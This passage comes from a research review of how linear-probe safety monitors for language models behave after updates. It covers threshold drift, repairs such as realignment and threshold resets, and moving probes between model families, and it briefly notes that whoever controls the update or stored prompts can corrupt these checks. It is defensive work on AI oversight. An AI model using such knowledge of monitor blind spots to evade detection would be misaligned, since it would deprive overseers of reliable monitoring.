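Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, using separate prompts to fit A. The frozen probe was still good enough in 105 of them, and realignment met the success criterion in the other 111. Of those 111, 51 were for the personal-data monitor, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high stakes and nine for XSTest. After realignment, AUROC for the personal-data monitor was between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. For harmfulness, it was between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951.

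Two controls tested whether an arbitrary matrix would also have helped. One replaced A with a random rotation. The other paired each new hidden state with the old state of a different prompt before fitting. Both made the probes perform much worse than they did with no correction, so the repair depends on pairing hidden states from the same prompt in the two models.

The criterion for success is weak, since a repair counts if it recovers at least half of the lost AUROC or brings a failed probe back above 0.70. A probe that falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and returns to 0.90 passes, and so does one that falls from 0.85 to 0.69 and returns to 0.71. The success rate of 111 out of 111 is therefore weaker evidence of recovery than the AUROC figures for the personal-data and harmfulness monitors, which show nearly full recovery.

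Realignment may work less well after heavier training. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study that followed probes through the stages of alignment training in OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B. In that study, label-free alignment closed much of the gap, but it sometimes fell short of a newly fitted probe or did worse than the frozen one. Duan tested only small adapters, which usually change a model less than full alignment training does. After a successful realignment, the developer still has to reset the threshold.

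### Predicting which monitors to recheck

Duan also trained models to predict how much a probe's AUROC will change before anyone tests the probe on the updated model. The inputs are the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and measurements such as the distance between the two classes in the original hidden states. Duan compared these models with a simple lookup table that predicts the average change in similar past cases.

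The scores below are Spearman correlations between the predicted and actual order of the changes, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each row gives the score on a different part of the data, which was left out of training.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 | +0.09 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
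| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.03 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 | +0.14 |

With enough time to recheck 30% of the cells, the trained predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the lookup table or random selection did.

The largest gains may be partly an artefact. When Duan left out LoRA, the nearly identical merged LoRA results stayed in the training data, so the "unseen" family was not really new. The gain was smallest for an unseen model, where the predictor could learn from only one other model. A developer adopting a new model would face this case, and two models are too few to judge the gain there.

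Duan recommends using the predictions only to decide which monitors to check first. For monitors like these four, whose labels depend only on the text, one pass over a few hundred labelled prompts can check every layer directly. Predictions could save more work for monitors that need new behaviour labels.

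## Released model updates: the ranking holds, the threshold does not

Duan judged frozen probes mainly by AUROC, which ignores the threshold. Shire and Kim froze a probe together with a threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the model with a public successor. In 18 such tests, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell to about one-eighteenth of its old value in another.

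### From base models to their successors

Shire and Kim test 16 updates of models with up to nine billion parameters, two of the updates on two datasets. For each update, they fit a probe on the older model at the layer where the probe works best, using the hidden states averaged over the prompt's tokens. A 1% threshold depends on a handful of high-scoring benign prompts, so one unlucky sample could distort it. They therefore randomly split the benign prompts 1,000 times into a group that sets *T* and a group that tests it, and average the results.

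Of the seven updates that start from a base model, six lead to the matching chat model and one leads to a newer base model. All the models received the prompts as raw text. The prompts in the table come from Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset. The second column gives the new false-positive rate as a multiple of the old one.

| Update | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
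| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | × 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | × 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B base to Llama-3.1-8B base | × 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to chat | × 3.1 | 38.0% → 57.0% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to chat | × 2.4 | 42.0% → 54.1% | 0.916 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to chat | × 2.2 | 41.1% → 53.5% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
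| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | × 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |

In the Mistral update, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple in the table is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 divisions.) Given 100,000 benign prompts like these and 1,000 harmful ones, the detector would flag 15,120 of the benign prompts instead of 1,010. It would also catch 791 of the harmful ones instead of 396, but only 5% of its flags would be correct, down from 28%. These benign prompts come from a safety dataset, so ordinary traffic could give different numbers.

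With the threshold reset to flag 1% of benign prompts on the chat model, the probe catches only 35.1% of the harmful ones, slightly fewer than on the base model. The higher detection rate therefore doesn't mean that the probe works better on the chat model. Users with innocent questions about alarming subjects would notice the change most. At a nearby layer, the Mistral detector went from flagging 5.3% of XSTest's safe prompts to flagging 48.0%.

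The false-positive rate also rose about threefold between the two Llama base models, neither of which has had alignment training, so a threshold can drift without it. A common similarity score for hidden states, which has a maximum of 1, was at least 0.993 at every layer for this pair, so an operator relying on it would have seen no reason to recheck the detector.

On WildGuardMix, the dataset Duan also used, the rate rose 9.5-fold for Mistral and 2.1-fold for Llama-3-8B. The problem also occurred when Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. The rate then at least doubled in seven of the nine tests that start from a base model, compared with eight for the linear probe.

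### From one chat model to the next

Of the other nine updates, eight start from a later point in development and one starts from the OLMo-2 base model. Five of the nine are single stages of alignment training. The other four replace a chat model with a newer release, and for these, each model receives the WildGuardMix prompts in its usual chat template.

| Update | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
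|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | × 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | × 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | × 1.17 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

The Mistral detector missed about a quarter of harmful prompts before the update and nearly two thirds after it. Its false alarms fell from about 1,000 per 100,000 benign prompts to about 55, so an operator who tracked only complaints from blocked users might have thought the detector had improved. The prompt format didn't change, but the release also altered settings for token positions and long inputs, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

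A low false-positive rate on one set of benign prompts doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. In the Phi update, the rate on WildGuardMix rose by only 17%, but the detector flagged XSTest's safe prompts 2.2 times as often as before.

Shire and Kim chose the nine later updates by a written rule before they had scores for any of them, so these updates give a fairer idea of how common the problem is. Three of the nine at least doubled or halved the false-positive rate, compared with eight of the nine tests that start from a base model and use raw text. The two groups differ in prompt format and kind of update, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The twofold cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary. In four of the ten tests classed as at least doubling the rate, the range across the random divisions includes a factor of 2.

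### Why a modest shift multiplies false alarms

Suppose the benign scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. The table shows what happens when an update moves or widens the curve but the threshold stays at 2.33.

| Average benign score | Spread | Benign prompts flagged | Flags per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
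| 0.5 | 1 | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.4% | 6,400 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.04% | 40 |

In the third row, the threshold is (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.53 spreads above the average instead of 2.33. Few benign scores are near the threshold at first, so a small shift of the whole curve moves a much denser part of it past the threshold.

If harmful prompts score 3 on average, also with a spread of 1, AUROC is 0.98 and the threshold catches 75% of them. If every score then falls by 1, AUROC stays the same but the threshold catches only 37% of the harmful prompts. These figures are close to those for the Mistral chat update, so a simple downward shift could account for most of that failure.

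Shire and Kim test this explanation with what they call a two-moment model, which uses only the average and spread of the benign scores. If these are μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model converts each old score *x* into

*x̃* = μ₁ + (*x* − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many converted scores reach the old threshold. It keeps the shape of the original scores, so it doesn't assume a bell curve.

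For the nine later updates, at seven layers each, the predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of the 63 cases. Many of those cases were easy to predict because the rate barely moved. Among the 22 cases where the rate changed by more than that factor, 77% of predictions were that close. Using only the shift in the average lowered this to 41%, so the change in spread matters. The method needs scores from the updated language model, so it can only explain a change after the update.

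How much the false-positive rate changes, relative to its target, also depends on the target. With a threshold set to flag 5% of benign prompts, a shift of 0.5 raises the rate to 12.6%, which is 2.5 times the target, compared with 3.4 times for a 1% target. In the real tests, the false-positive rate changed by a factor of two or more for six of the 18 detectors at a 5% target, compared with 11 at a 1% target. But the higher target can still produce more false alarms, even when the relative increase is smaller. In the Mistral base-to-chat update, the 5% threshold flagged roughly a quarter of benign prompts.

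### One stage of alignment training at a time

If the Hidden State Filter suits only models with similar alignment training, as claimed, a detector should fail when that training changes. OLMo-2 and Tulu-3, a family built on Llama-3.1-8B, allow a direct test because their developers released a model after each training stage. For each step in the table, Shire and Kim fitted a new probe and threshold to the earlier model and applied them unchanged to the later one. The last column shows results from separate probes that use only the final token instead of an average over the user's message.

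| Step | Harmful prompts caught | False-positive rate, averaged tokens | False-positive rate, last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to SFT | 71.0% → 89.8% | × 5.9 | × 0.53 |
| OLMo-2, SFT to DPO | 82.9% → 83.7% | × 1.05 | × 1.15 |
| OLMo-2, DPO to final | 83.1% → 83.5% | × 1.06 | × 1.06 |
| Tulu-3, SFT to DPO | 82.5% → 77.8% | × 0.78 | × 1.14 |
| Tulu-3, DPO to final | 82.8% → 81.4% | × 0.91 | × 0.75 |

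With averaged tokens, AUROC changed by at most 0.003 at any step, including the one from the base model to supervised fine-tuning. The detector therefore ranked examples about as well after alignment training began and after the training method changed. After supervised fine-tuning, the threshold also kept working reasonably well. This is good evidence that a detector can transfer between models with different alignment recipes, as long as the models descend from one another.

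The jump at the supervised stage is harder to interpret because the prompt format changed along with the weights, from raw text for the OLMo-2 base model to a chat template for its successor. In a separate test that used raw text for both the base model and the final chat model, the rate rose 3.1-fold, so part of the drift seems to come from the weights. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give the effect of the template, because the tests used different datasets and one of them spans all three stages.

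Whether an update raises or lowers a probe's false-positive rate depends on how the probe reads the prompt. After the base-to-SFT step, the last-token probe flagged about half as many benign prompts, while the averaging probe flagged almost six times as many. For Llama chat, the rate rose to 2.3 times its earlier value with the averaging probe but fell to half with the last-token probe. None of the nine later updates doubled the false-positive rate of a last-token probe, and three at least halved it. An operator can't assume that an update that causes false alarms in one detector will do the same in another.

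Later stages can also make a last-token probe less reliable. From SFT to DPO in OLMo-2, the probe's false-positive rate on WildGuardMix rose by 15%, but it flagged XSTest's safe prompts 3.2 times as often.

According to Shire and Kim, two anonymous studies of OLMo-3, both under peer review, found that supervised fine-tuning matters most. *Fighting the Drift*, which also tested realignment, found that most of the gap between frozen and newly fitted probes appears after this stage. *The Base Case*, which also covers Apertus-8B, set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate. The probes kept their rankings but the thresholds drifted, though less when the starting model already had alignment training.

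Probes for other properties show a similar pattern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined probes that detect whether a prompt looks like a test of the model. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the probe's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 between the base model and its successors, but at least 0.998 between the SFT, DPO and final reasoning models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well a probe could recover information given earlier in the prompt. In OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy rose from 79% to 95% at the supervised stage and then levelled off.

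The later stages do change how a model behaves, at least in OLMo-3. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that preference training raised the rate of unsafe answers in both the ordinary chat and reasoning versions. Reinforcement learning then lowered the rate on one of two benchmarks, but not to the level of the supervised chat model. A harm detector's stability is therefore weak evidence that the model still refuses, and a detector trained on behaviour labels could drift at stages where a harm detector doesn't.

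### Safety data and general data

Released models differ in many ways at once, so Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one base model, Mistral-7B v0.1, on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, and on two safety datasets, HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF. All the runs used LoRA with the same settings and lasted 25, 100 or 400 steps. The table gives the share of benign prompts that the frozen detector flagged at its worst layer, against a target of 1%.

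| Training data | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general) | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 21% | 10% |
| HH-harmless (safety) | 34% | 12% |

The gap extends beyond the worst layer. Averaged over all layers on a logarithmic scale, the detectors' distance from their target was 5.4 to 7.0 times as large after safety training as after general training, including in the 400-step runs.

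PKU-SafeRLHF provides cleaner evidence than HH-harmless, because some HH-harmless conversations contained prompts from the test set. This overlap could have affected the scores, but removing those prompts didn't change the conclusion. Shire and Kim trained only one model for each dataset and length, so the exact multiples could change with another random seed.

They then measured how far and in which direction training moved the average hidden state of the benign prompts. Every shift was nearly at right angles to the probe's direction *w*, but a long shift can change the scores even if only a small part of it lies along *w*. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, the shift was 51 units long and had a cosine of 0.041 with *w*, which moves benign prompts about 51 × 0.041 = 2.1 units towards the harmful side. After 25 steps on Alpaca, it was 29 units long with a cosine of −0.001, which moves them about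 0.04 units the other way.

This suggests that safety training makes the old probe score harmless prompts more like harmful ones, though Shire and Kim offer this only as an interpretation. The cause may be that the model itself becomes more cautious. The largest errors came after just 25 steps, although Shire and Kim had predicted that longer training would do more damage. Even a very short fine-tuning run is therefore a reason to recheck the threshold.

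### Finding and repairing a shifted threshold

An operator can check a detector by running stored benign prompts through the updated model and counting how many reach the old threshold. Shire and Kim compared this count with other checks in 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, all starting from a base model. They called a detector damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half.

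| Check | Damaged detectors found | Undamaged detectors cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC falls by 0.05 or ends below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Count of stored benign prompts above *T* | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Estimate from their average and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Statistical test for any change in their scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC check, which uses Duan's criteria, misses almost all the damage because the damage rarely affects the ranking. The general statistical test finds nearly all of it but also flags almost half of the healthy detectors. Counting does about as well as the more elaborate estimate, so operators have little reason to use anything more complicated.

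Resetting the threshold on the same stored prompts is the simplest repair. In the nine tests that start from a base model, it brought the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It requires one pass of 1,000 prompts through the new model and no new labels, but the operator must have kept the prompts themselves, not just their old scores. The prompts must also resemble those used to set the original threshold. According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case* found that benign prompts from another source left the rate off target.

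Resetting the threshold can't improve the ranking, so any real loss of accuracy remains. After the Mistral base-to-chat update, the reset detector caught 62.6% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, down from 71.3%. In the tests on other models, it caught about as many as before or more. Fitting a new probe wouldn't usually have helped much, as the median gain in AUROC over 16 series of tests was 0.002.

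Realignment, Duan's method of mapping new hidden states back to the old ones, is a poor substitute for resetting the threshold. Shire and Kim applied it, with the threshold unchanged, to nine tests starting from base models, the nine later updates and their nine fine-tuned models. The false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with the orthogonal Procrustes method. AUROC was acceptable throughout, but it had been acceptable before realignment too.

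One possible reason is that ridge regression shrinks the mapped states towards their average and so narrows the spread of the scores. Tests of this explanation in an earlier run gave mixed results. Whatever the reason, a detector whose ranking hasn't worsened doesn't need realignment.

Another repair recalculates the mean and standard deviation used to standardise each coordinate. It works fairly well when the new sample has the same mix of harmful and benign prompts as the training data, with false-positive rates of 1.0 to 1.7 times the target. When the new sample was live traffic that was 99% benign, the rate was 4.7 to 24 times the target. The original mean lay between the harmful and benign groups, but the new one lies almost at the centre of the benign group, so subtracting it moves benign prompts towards the threshold.

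Live traffic also causes problems for a repair that keeps the threshold at the same rank among recent scores. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% around the time of the update, this method raised the threshold to keep the number of flags down, and detection on Aegis 2.0 fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%. Stored benign prompts avoid both problems because the operator controls what they contain. However, anyone who controls the update or the stored prompts can make these checks give wrong results.

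### The disagreement with Duan over AUROC

Duan found that more than 40% of probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC after LoRA fine-tuning. Applying the same criteria to averages over five probes, Shire and Kim found no such loss in any of their 18 main tests or at the chosen layer in any of their nine fine-tuned models. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Duan | Shire and Kim |
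|---|---|---|
| Layers | Six fixed layers, all counted | Best layer on the older model |
| Hidden state | Last token | Average over tokens |
| Penalty on large weights | Not reported | Strong, chosen on held-out prompts |
| Prompt format | Chat template | Raw text or chat template |
| Fine-tuned models | Two chat models | One base model |

The choice of layer explains some of the difference. Shire and Kim saw larger falls in AUROC away from the best layer, but these were rare even across all the layers they tested. Only two of the 156 combinations that start from a base model met the criteria for a stale probe.

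Reading only the last token is a more promising explanation. When OLMo-2 went from base to SFT, last-token probes lost 0.048 AUROC, while averaging probes gained 0.003. Last-token probes also lost more than averaging probes in the Qwen chat update (0.019 versus 0.004) and the Mistral chat update (0.012 versus 0.004). A single token's state may depend heavily on what the model is about to write, which fine-tuning changes, while averaging over the message dilutes that effect. However, the last-token probes also used newly chosen layers and penalties, which may have contributed. In the other six updates, they lost at most 0.003, so the choice of token doesn't always matter.

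The strength of the penalty probably contributes too. The worst loss grew when Shire and Kim used a weaker penalty, and Duan may also have used a weak one.

Prompt format seems to matter less. Six of the nine later updates kept the same chat format, as Duan did, and AUROC for the averaging probes changed by at most 0.004. A new format can move a threshold a long way, but there is little sign of a large loss in ranking when the format stays the same.

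The fine-tuning is the hardest part to compare. Both studies used rank-16 adapters, but Duan doesn't report the learning rate or the number of steps. Shire and Kim report both, and their training was heavy enough to multiply the false-positive rate many times over. Their 25-step HH-harmless run had the largest average loss in AUROC at the chosen layer, 0.047, which is just under the cutoff for a big drop. One of that run's five probes lost 0.055, which would have counted as a big drop in Duan's study because he classified each probe separately.

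Differences in what the probes detect can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, either. Duan's personal-data monitor was the most fragile, and Shire and Kim tested nothing like it. But Duan's harmfulness monitor also often lost accuracy, and its labels came from WildGuardMix, one of the two datasets Shire and Kim used.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the size of the disagreement remains unexplained. Researchers could narrow down the cause by taking one of Duan's adapters and fitting four harmfulness probes at the same layer, one for each combination of token choice (last token or average over tokens) and penalty (weak or strong). If only the averaged, strongly penalised probe kept its AUROC, the design of the detector would explain the difference. If all four failed, the cause would more likely be the model or its fine-tuning.

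## Moving a detector between independently trained model families

Updates and fine-tuning start from an existing model's weights, but a developer who replaces Llama with Mistral gets a model that another company trained separately. There is no reason to expect its internal coordinates to match Llama's. Bakker and Louizos tested such a move and found that ordinary probes failed completely. Their anchor method recovered most of the lost accuracy on some models and very little on others.

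### Exchanging probes between Llama and Mistral

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 both have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on one will run on the other. Bakker and Louizos fitted linear probes at layer 25 of each model to detect unsafe responses, using labels from Llama-Guard-3-8B, then tested each probe on the other model. Across two datasets and both directions of transfer, AUROC ranged from 0.444 to 0.558 and averaged 0.497, which is no better than guessing.

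They also swapped probes that predict, for trivia questions, either the option a model will choose or the correct one. The average AUROC was again near chance, at 0.480, but individual results ranged from 0.196 to 0.695. An AUROC of 0.196 means the probe ranked the prompts mostly backwards, and reversing its sign would have given 0.804. The old direction is arbitrary in the new model, so it can line up with or against the right one by accident, and an operator without labels cannot tell which has happened.

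The cosine similarity between probes from separately trained models doesn't show whether the models represent harm differently, because it multiplies each coordinate of one probe by the same-numbered coordinate of the other, and that pairing is arbitrary. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* reports cosine similarities below 0.02 for probes from four model families. Errors in the study's code undermine those figures, but even correct ones wouldn't show that each family represents harm differently.

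The theorem behind QuaRot shows that a model's hidden states can be rotated at random without changing its output. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between the original probe and its rotated counterpart would typically be about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, positive or negative. By this measure, two copies of the same model would look as unrelated as Llama and Mistral. The cosine is informative only when two models share coordinates, as a base model and its chat version largely do.

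### Angles to a shared set of prompts

The anchor method of Bakker and Louizos replaces a model's own coordinates with a prompt's angles to *k* anchor prompts. The angle between two hidden states *u* and *v* is

*s*(*u*, *v*) = arccos(*u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖))

For a new prompt *x* and anchors *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, the description is

*r*(*x*) = [*s*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*a*₁)), *s*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*a*₂)), …, *s*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*a*ₖ))]

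The probe is an ordinary linear classifier on these *k* numbers. In the following example, each hidden state has two numbers in model A and three in model B. Anchor 1 is a harmful request, and anchors 2 and 3 are harmless.

| Prompt | State in A | State in B | Angle to the new prompt in A | Angle to the new prompt in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 30° | 30° |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 3, 0) | 60° | 60° |
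| Anchor 3 | (−1, 1) | (0, 2, −2) | 105° | 105° |
| New prompt | (1.73, 1) | (0, 1, 1.73) | | |

The new prompt has the same representation, (30, 60, 105), in both models. A probe trained on A with weights (−1, 0.5, 0.5) gives it a score of −30 + 30 + 52.5 = 52.5, which is positive and therefore classed as harmful. The probe gives the same score on B, even though B is wider.

The example works perfectly because B arranges the prompts exactly as A does, apart from a rotation and the lengths of the vectors. Stretching the space in one direction would change the angles. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 90 degrees apart, but tripling the first coordinate gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are about 37 degrees apart. The linear maps in Lee and Kondor's theorem can include such stretches, so even two models with identical outputs may give different angles.

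A probe on the angles at one layer would still need a corresponding layer in the new model. Bakker and Louizos avoid this choice by joining the hidden states of all layers into one long vector, *g*, and measuring angles between the joined vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, *g* has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, but the description of a prompt still has only *k*. The dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer:

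*g*(*x*)·*g*(*a*) = *h*₀(*x*)·*h*₀(*a*) + … + *h*₃₁(*x*)·*h*₃₁(*a*)

The whole-network version doesn't rescale the layers first, so the layers with the longest vectors, usually the later ones, count most. It did about as well as choosing a single layer using labelled data from the source models. For safety probes moved between models, both approaches scored 0.864 on one dataset, and the whole-network version scored 0.836 against 0.820 on the other.

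To prepare a new model, a developer runs the anchors through it once and stores the hidden states. This requires no labels or training.

Separately trained models arrange prompts in partly similar ways, even across model families. In a matching test, Bakker and Louizos gave an algorithm only the distances among 600 anchors in each of two models, without showing which anchors matched. It paired 20.7% of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% for random pairing. When the models came from different families, the share was 10.3% on one dataset and 5.3% on the other.

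### Safety probes moved among six models

The main safety experiment uses behaviour labels for responses by two Llama models, one Mistral model and three Qwen models. The prompts come from BeaverTails, which is a curated safety dataset, and Toxic-chat, which contains real conversations between users and a chatbot. The probe computes the angles to 600 anchors for every token of a response and averages them. Each model serves in turn as the target, with the other five as possible sources.

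| Probe | AUROC, BeaverTails | AUROC, Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same model | 0.965 | 0.886 |
| Anchored, same model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Anchored, moved, average over sources | 0.811 | 0.816 |
| Anchored, moved, selected source | 0.864 | 0.836 |

Switching to angles reduces the probe's performance only slightly on the same model. After the move to another model family, the selected probe keeps 81% of the anchored probe's advantage over guessing on BeaverTails ((0.864 − 0.5)/(0.949 − 0.5)) and 90% on Toxic-chat. The 85% in the paper's abstract is the average over the two datasets.

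The selection uses no labels from the target, but it needs labelled responses from all five source models, because Bakker and Louizos test each source probe on the other four and pick the one with the best average. A developer with labels for a single model should expect results closer to the third row, or 69% and 84% of the advantage. Choosing between only two source models brought the BeaverTails average to 0.865.

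The loss looks larger at a fixed false-positive rate. The table shows the share of unsafe responses a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 10% of safe ones.

| Anchored probe | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 82.0% | 65.9% |
| Moved, average over sources | 55.4% | 47.7% |
| Moved, selected source | 63.5% | 53.0% |

Among 10,000 responses like those to the BeaverTails prompts, 400 of them unsafe, the selected probe would catch 254 of the unsafe responses and a same-model probe would catch 328. At a 10% false-positive rate, each would also flag 960 safe responses. That rate is far looser than the 1% that Shire and Kim used.

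These figures also assume a threshold that suits the new model, because they come from that model's own labelled test responses. An operator would have to reset the threshold using safe responses from the new model. If 98% of the model's responses are safe, unlabelled responses would work almost as well for a target false-positive rate of 10%. For a target of 1%, most of the flagged responses could be unsafe, and the threshold would end up too high.

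Anchoring didn't rescue every swap between Llama and Mistral.

| Dataset | Direction | Ordinary probe | Anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Llama to Mistral | 0.558 | 0.829 |
| BeaverTails | Mistral to Llama | 0.487 | 0.429 |
| Toxic-chat | Llama to Mistral | 0.497 | 0.895 |
| Toxic-chat | Mistral to Llama | 0.444 | 0.824 |

Mistral was the worst source of the six. Its probe averaged an AUROC of 0.664 on the other models across both datasets, while the other five sources averaged 0.821 to 0.876. Yet probes moved to Mistral worked about as well as those moved to most other models. Mistral gave unsafe responses to 12.2% of the BeaverTails prompts, compared with 2.0% to 6.6% for the rest. Bakker and Louizos point out that this higher rate doesn't explain the poor transfer by itself, since AUROC doesn't depend on the share of unsafe examples. But the kind of example may matter,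 because a model that readily complies with blunt requests writes responses that stricter models never write, and a probe trained on them may learn different cues. Bakker and Louizos did not test this explanation.

Probes moved within a family averaged an AUROC of 0.849, only slightly better than the 0.808 for probes moved between families. Similarity in model size made no difference. No measurement made without labels reliably predicted which moves would work. The agreement between two models' anchor distances had a correlation of only 0.15 with AUROC, and the 95% interval included zero. A developer can therefore move a probe without labels but needs some labels to find out whether it works.

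Changing the dataset can lower a detector's score more than changing the model. The anchored probe, trained on BeaverTails and tested on Toxic-chat, scored 0.702 on its own model and 0.651 when it was also moved to another model.

### New families and very few unsafe responses

Bakker and Louizos then fixed their choice of probes and applied them to three models from families outside the original six. They also fitted a new anchored probe to each model to check whether the signal was present. The figures after ± are standard errors over repeated runs.

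| Target | Dataset | New probe | Moved probe | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | BeaverTails | 0.951 | 0.792 ± 0.030 | 1.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | BeaverTails | 0.856 | 0.630 ± 0.075 | 4.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | BeaverTails | 0.852 | 0.575 ± 0.126 | 1.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Toxic-chat | 0.896 | 0.876 ± 0.014 | 9.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Toxic-chat | 0.869 | 0.726 ± 0.114 | 11.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Toxic-chat | 0.731 | 0.669 ± 0.038 | 10.3% |

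For OLMo-3 on Toxic-chat, the moved probe did nearly as well as a new one. For GPT-OSS on BeaverTails, its advantage over guessing was about a fifth of the new probe's. The moved probe also scored low for GPT-OSS on Toxic-chat, but for a different reason, since the new probe did poorly there too.

The BeaverTails figures rest on very few unsafe responses. Each test set has 200 responses, so a rate of 1.5% means only three are unsafe. Moving one of those three from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower AUROC by 0.33. One of the three OLMo-3 runs had no unsafe test responses, which left AUROC undefined, so that average covers only two runs. However, scarcity can't explain all the losses. Gemma gave unsafe responses to 11.8% of the Toxic-chat prompts, and the moved probe still scored well below the new one on average.

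Anyone who needs behaviour labels for a well-aligned model will run into the same shortage of unsafe responses. At a rate of 1.5%, collecting 100 unsafe responses means generating and judging about 6,700 responses, compared with about 820 at Mistral's rate of 12.2%. These rates come from prompts already selected to favour unsafe responses. Bakker and Louizos had screened the datasets with Qwen3-4B and, as far as the supply allowed, kept prompts that drew unsafe responses from it.

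Errors by the guard model also matter more when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose 15 of 1,000 responses are unsafe and the guard model finds them all, but also marks 1% of the safe ones as unsafe. That adds about ten false labels, so about two fifths of the responses marked unsafe would actually be safe.

Screening prompts on the target model can increase the share of unsafe responses. In a separate experiment, Bakker and Louizos chose BeaverTails prompts that had drawn unsafe responses from Llama-3.1-8B and filled the rest of the set with others. Llama-3.1-8B then gave unsafe responses 29.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% on the prompts screened with Qwen3-4B. The two experiments also differed in response length, so the screening may not account for the whole increase. The prompts screened with Llama-3.1-8B drew unsafe responses from Qwen3-4B only 3.2% of the time. A developer would therefore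 have to repeat the screening for each model, and it would find few suitable prompts for a model that rarely responds unsafely.

Prompt-harm labels avoid the shortage of unsafe examples, because a dataset in which half the prompts are harmful has the same balance for every model. For behaviour labels, the shortage is the best argument for moving a probe, since a model that gives unsafe responses more often can supply the examples. But more unsafe examples may not make a probe more useful, since Mistral gave the most unsafe responses on BeaverTails and its probe was the least useful.

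### When the property is readable but the probe fails

Transfer failed most clearly in mathematics. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict, after a model has written 128 tokens of a solution, whether its final answer will be correct. Among four models from different families, the selected moved probe averaged 0.780, compared with 0.818 for anchored probes on their own model. On GPT-OSS-20B, the moved probe scored 0.524, but a new anchored probe scored 0.787, so the information was present in the model's angles.

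Anchoring can fail in this way because it fixes the meaning of each coordinate but not how the property relates to it. In the source model, promising solutions might lie close to anchor 1 and far from anchor 2, while the reverse is true in the target model. A new probe trained on the target would learn the opposite weights, but the old probe would rank the solutions backwards. With hundreds of anchors, some relations may hold and others reverse, which would leave the old probe near chance.

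The failure is specific to the task, since probes that predict the correct answer to trivia questions averaged 0.944 when moved to GPT-OSS. Unlike the source models, GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. Bakker and Louizos mention this as a possible cause but can't separate it from other differences. GPT-OSS also reasons before it answers, so its first 128 tokens may differ in kind from the opening of an ordinary solution.

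Trivia probes failed when moved to weak models. On two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Llama-3.2-3B picked the right answer only 55.8% of the time. Probes moved to it averaged 0.464, although its own probe worked well. Across all the trivia tests, moved probes did better on more accurate target models. They may mostly detect which answer the model favours, which is a poor guide to the right answer when the model is often wrong.

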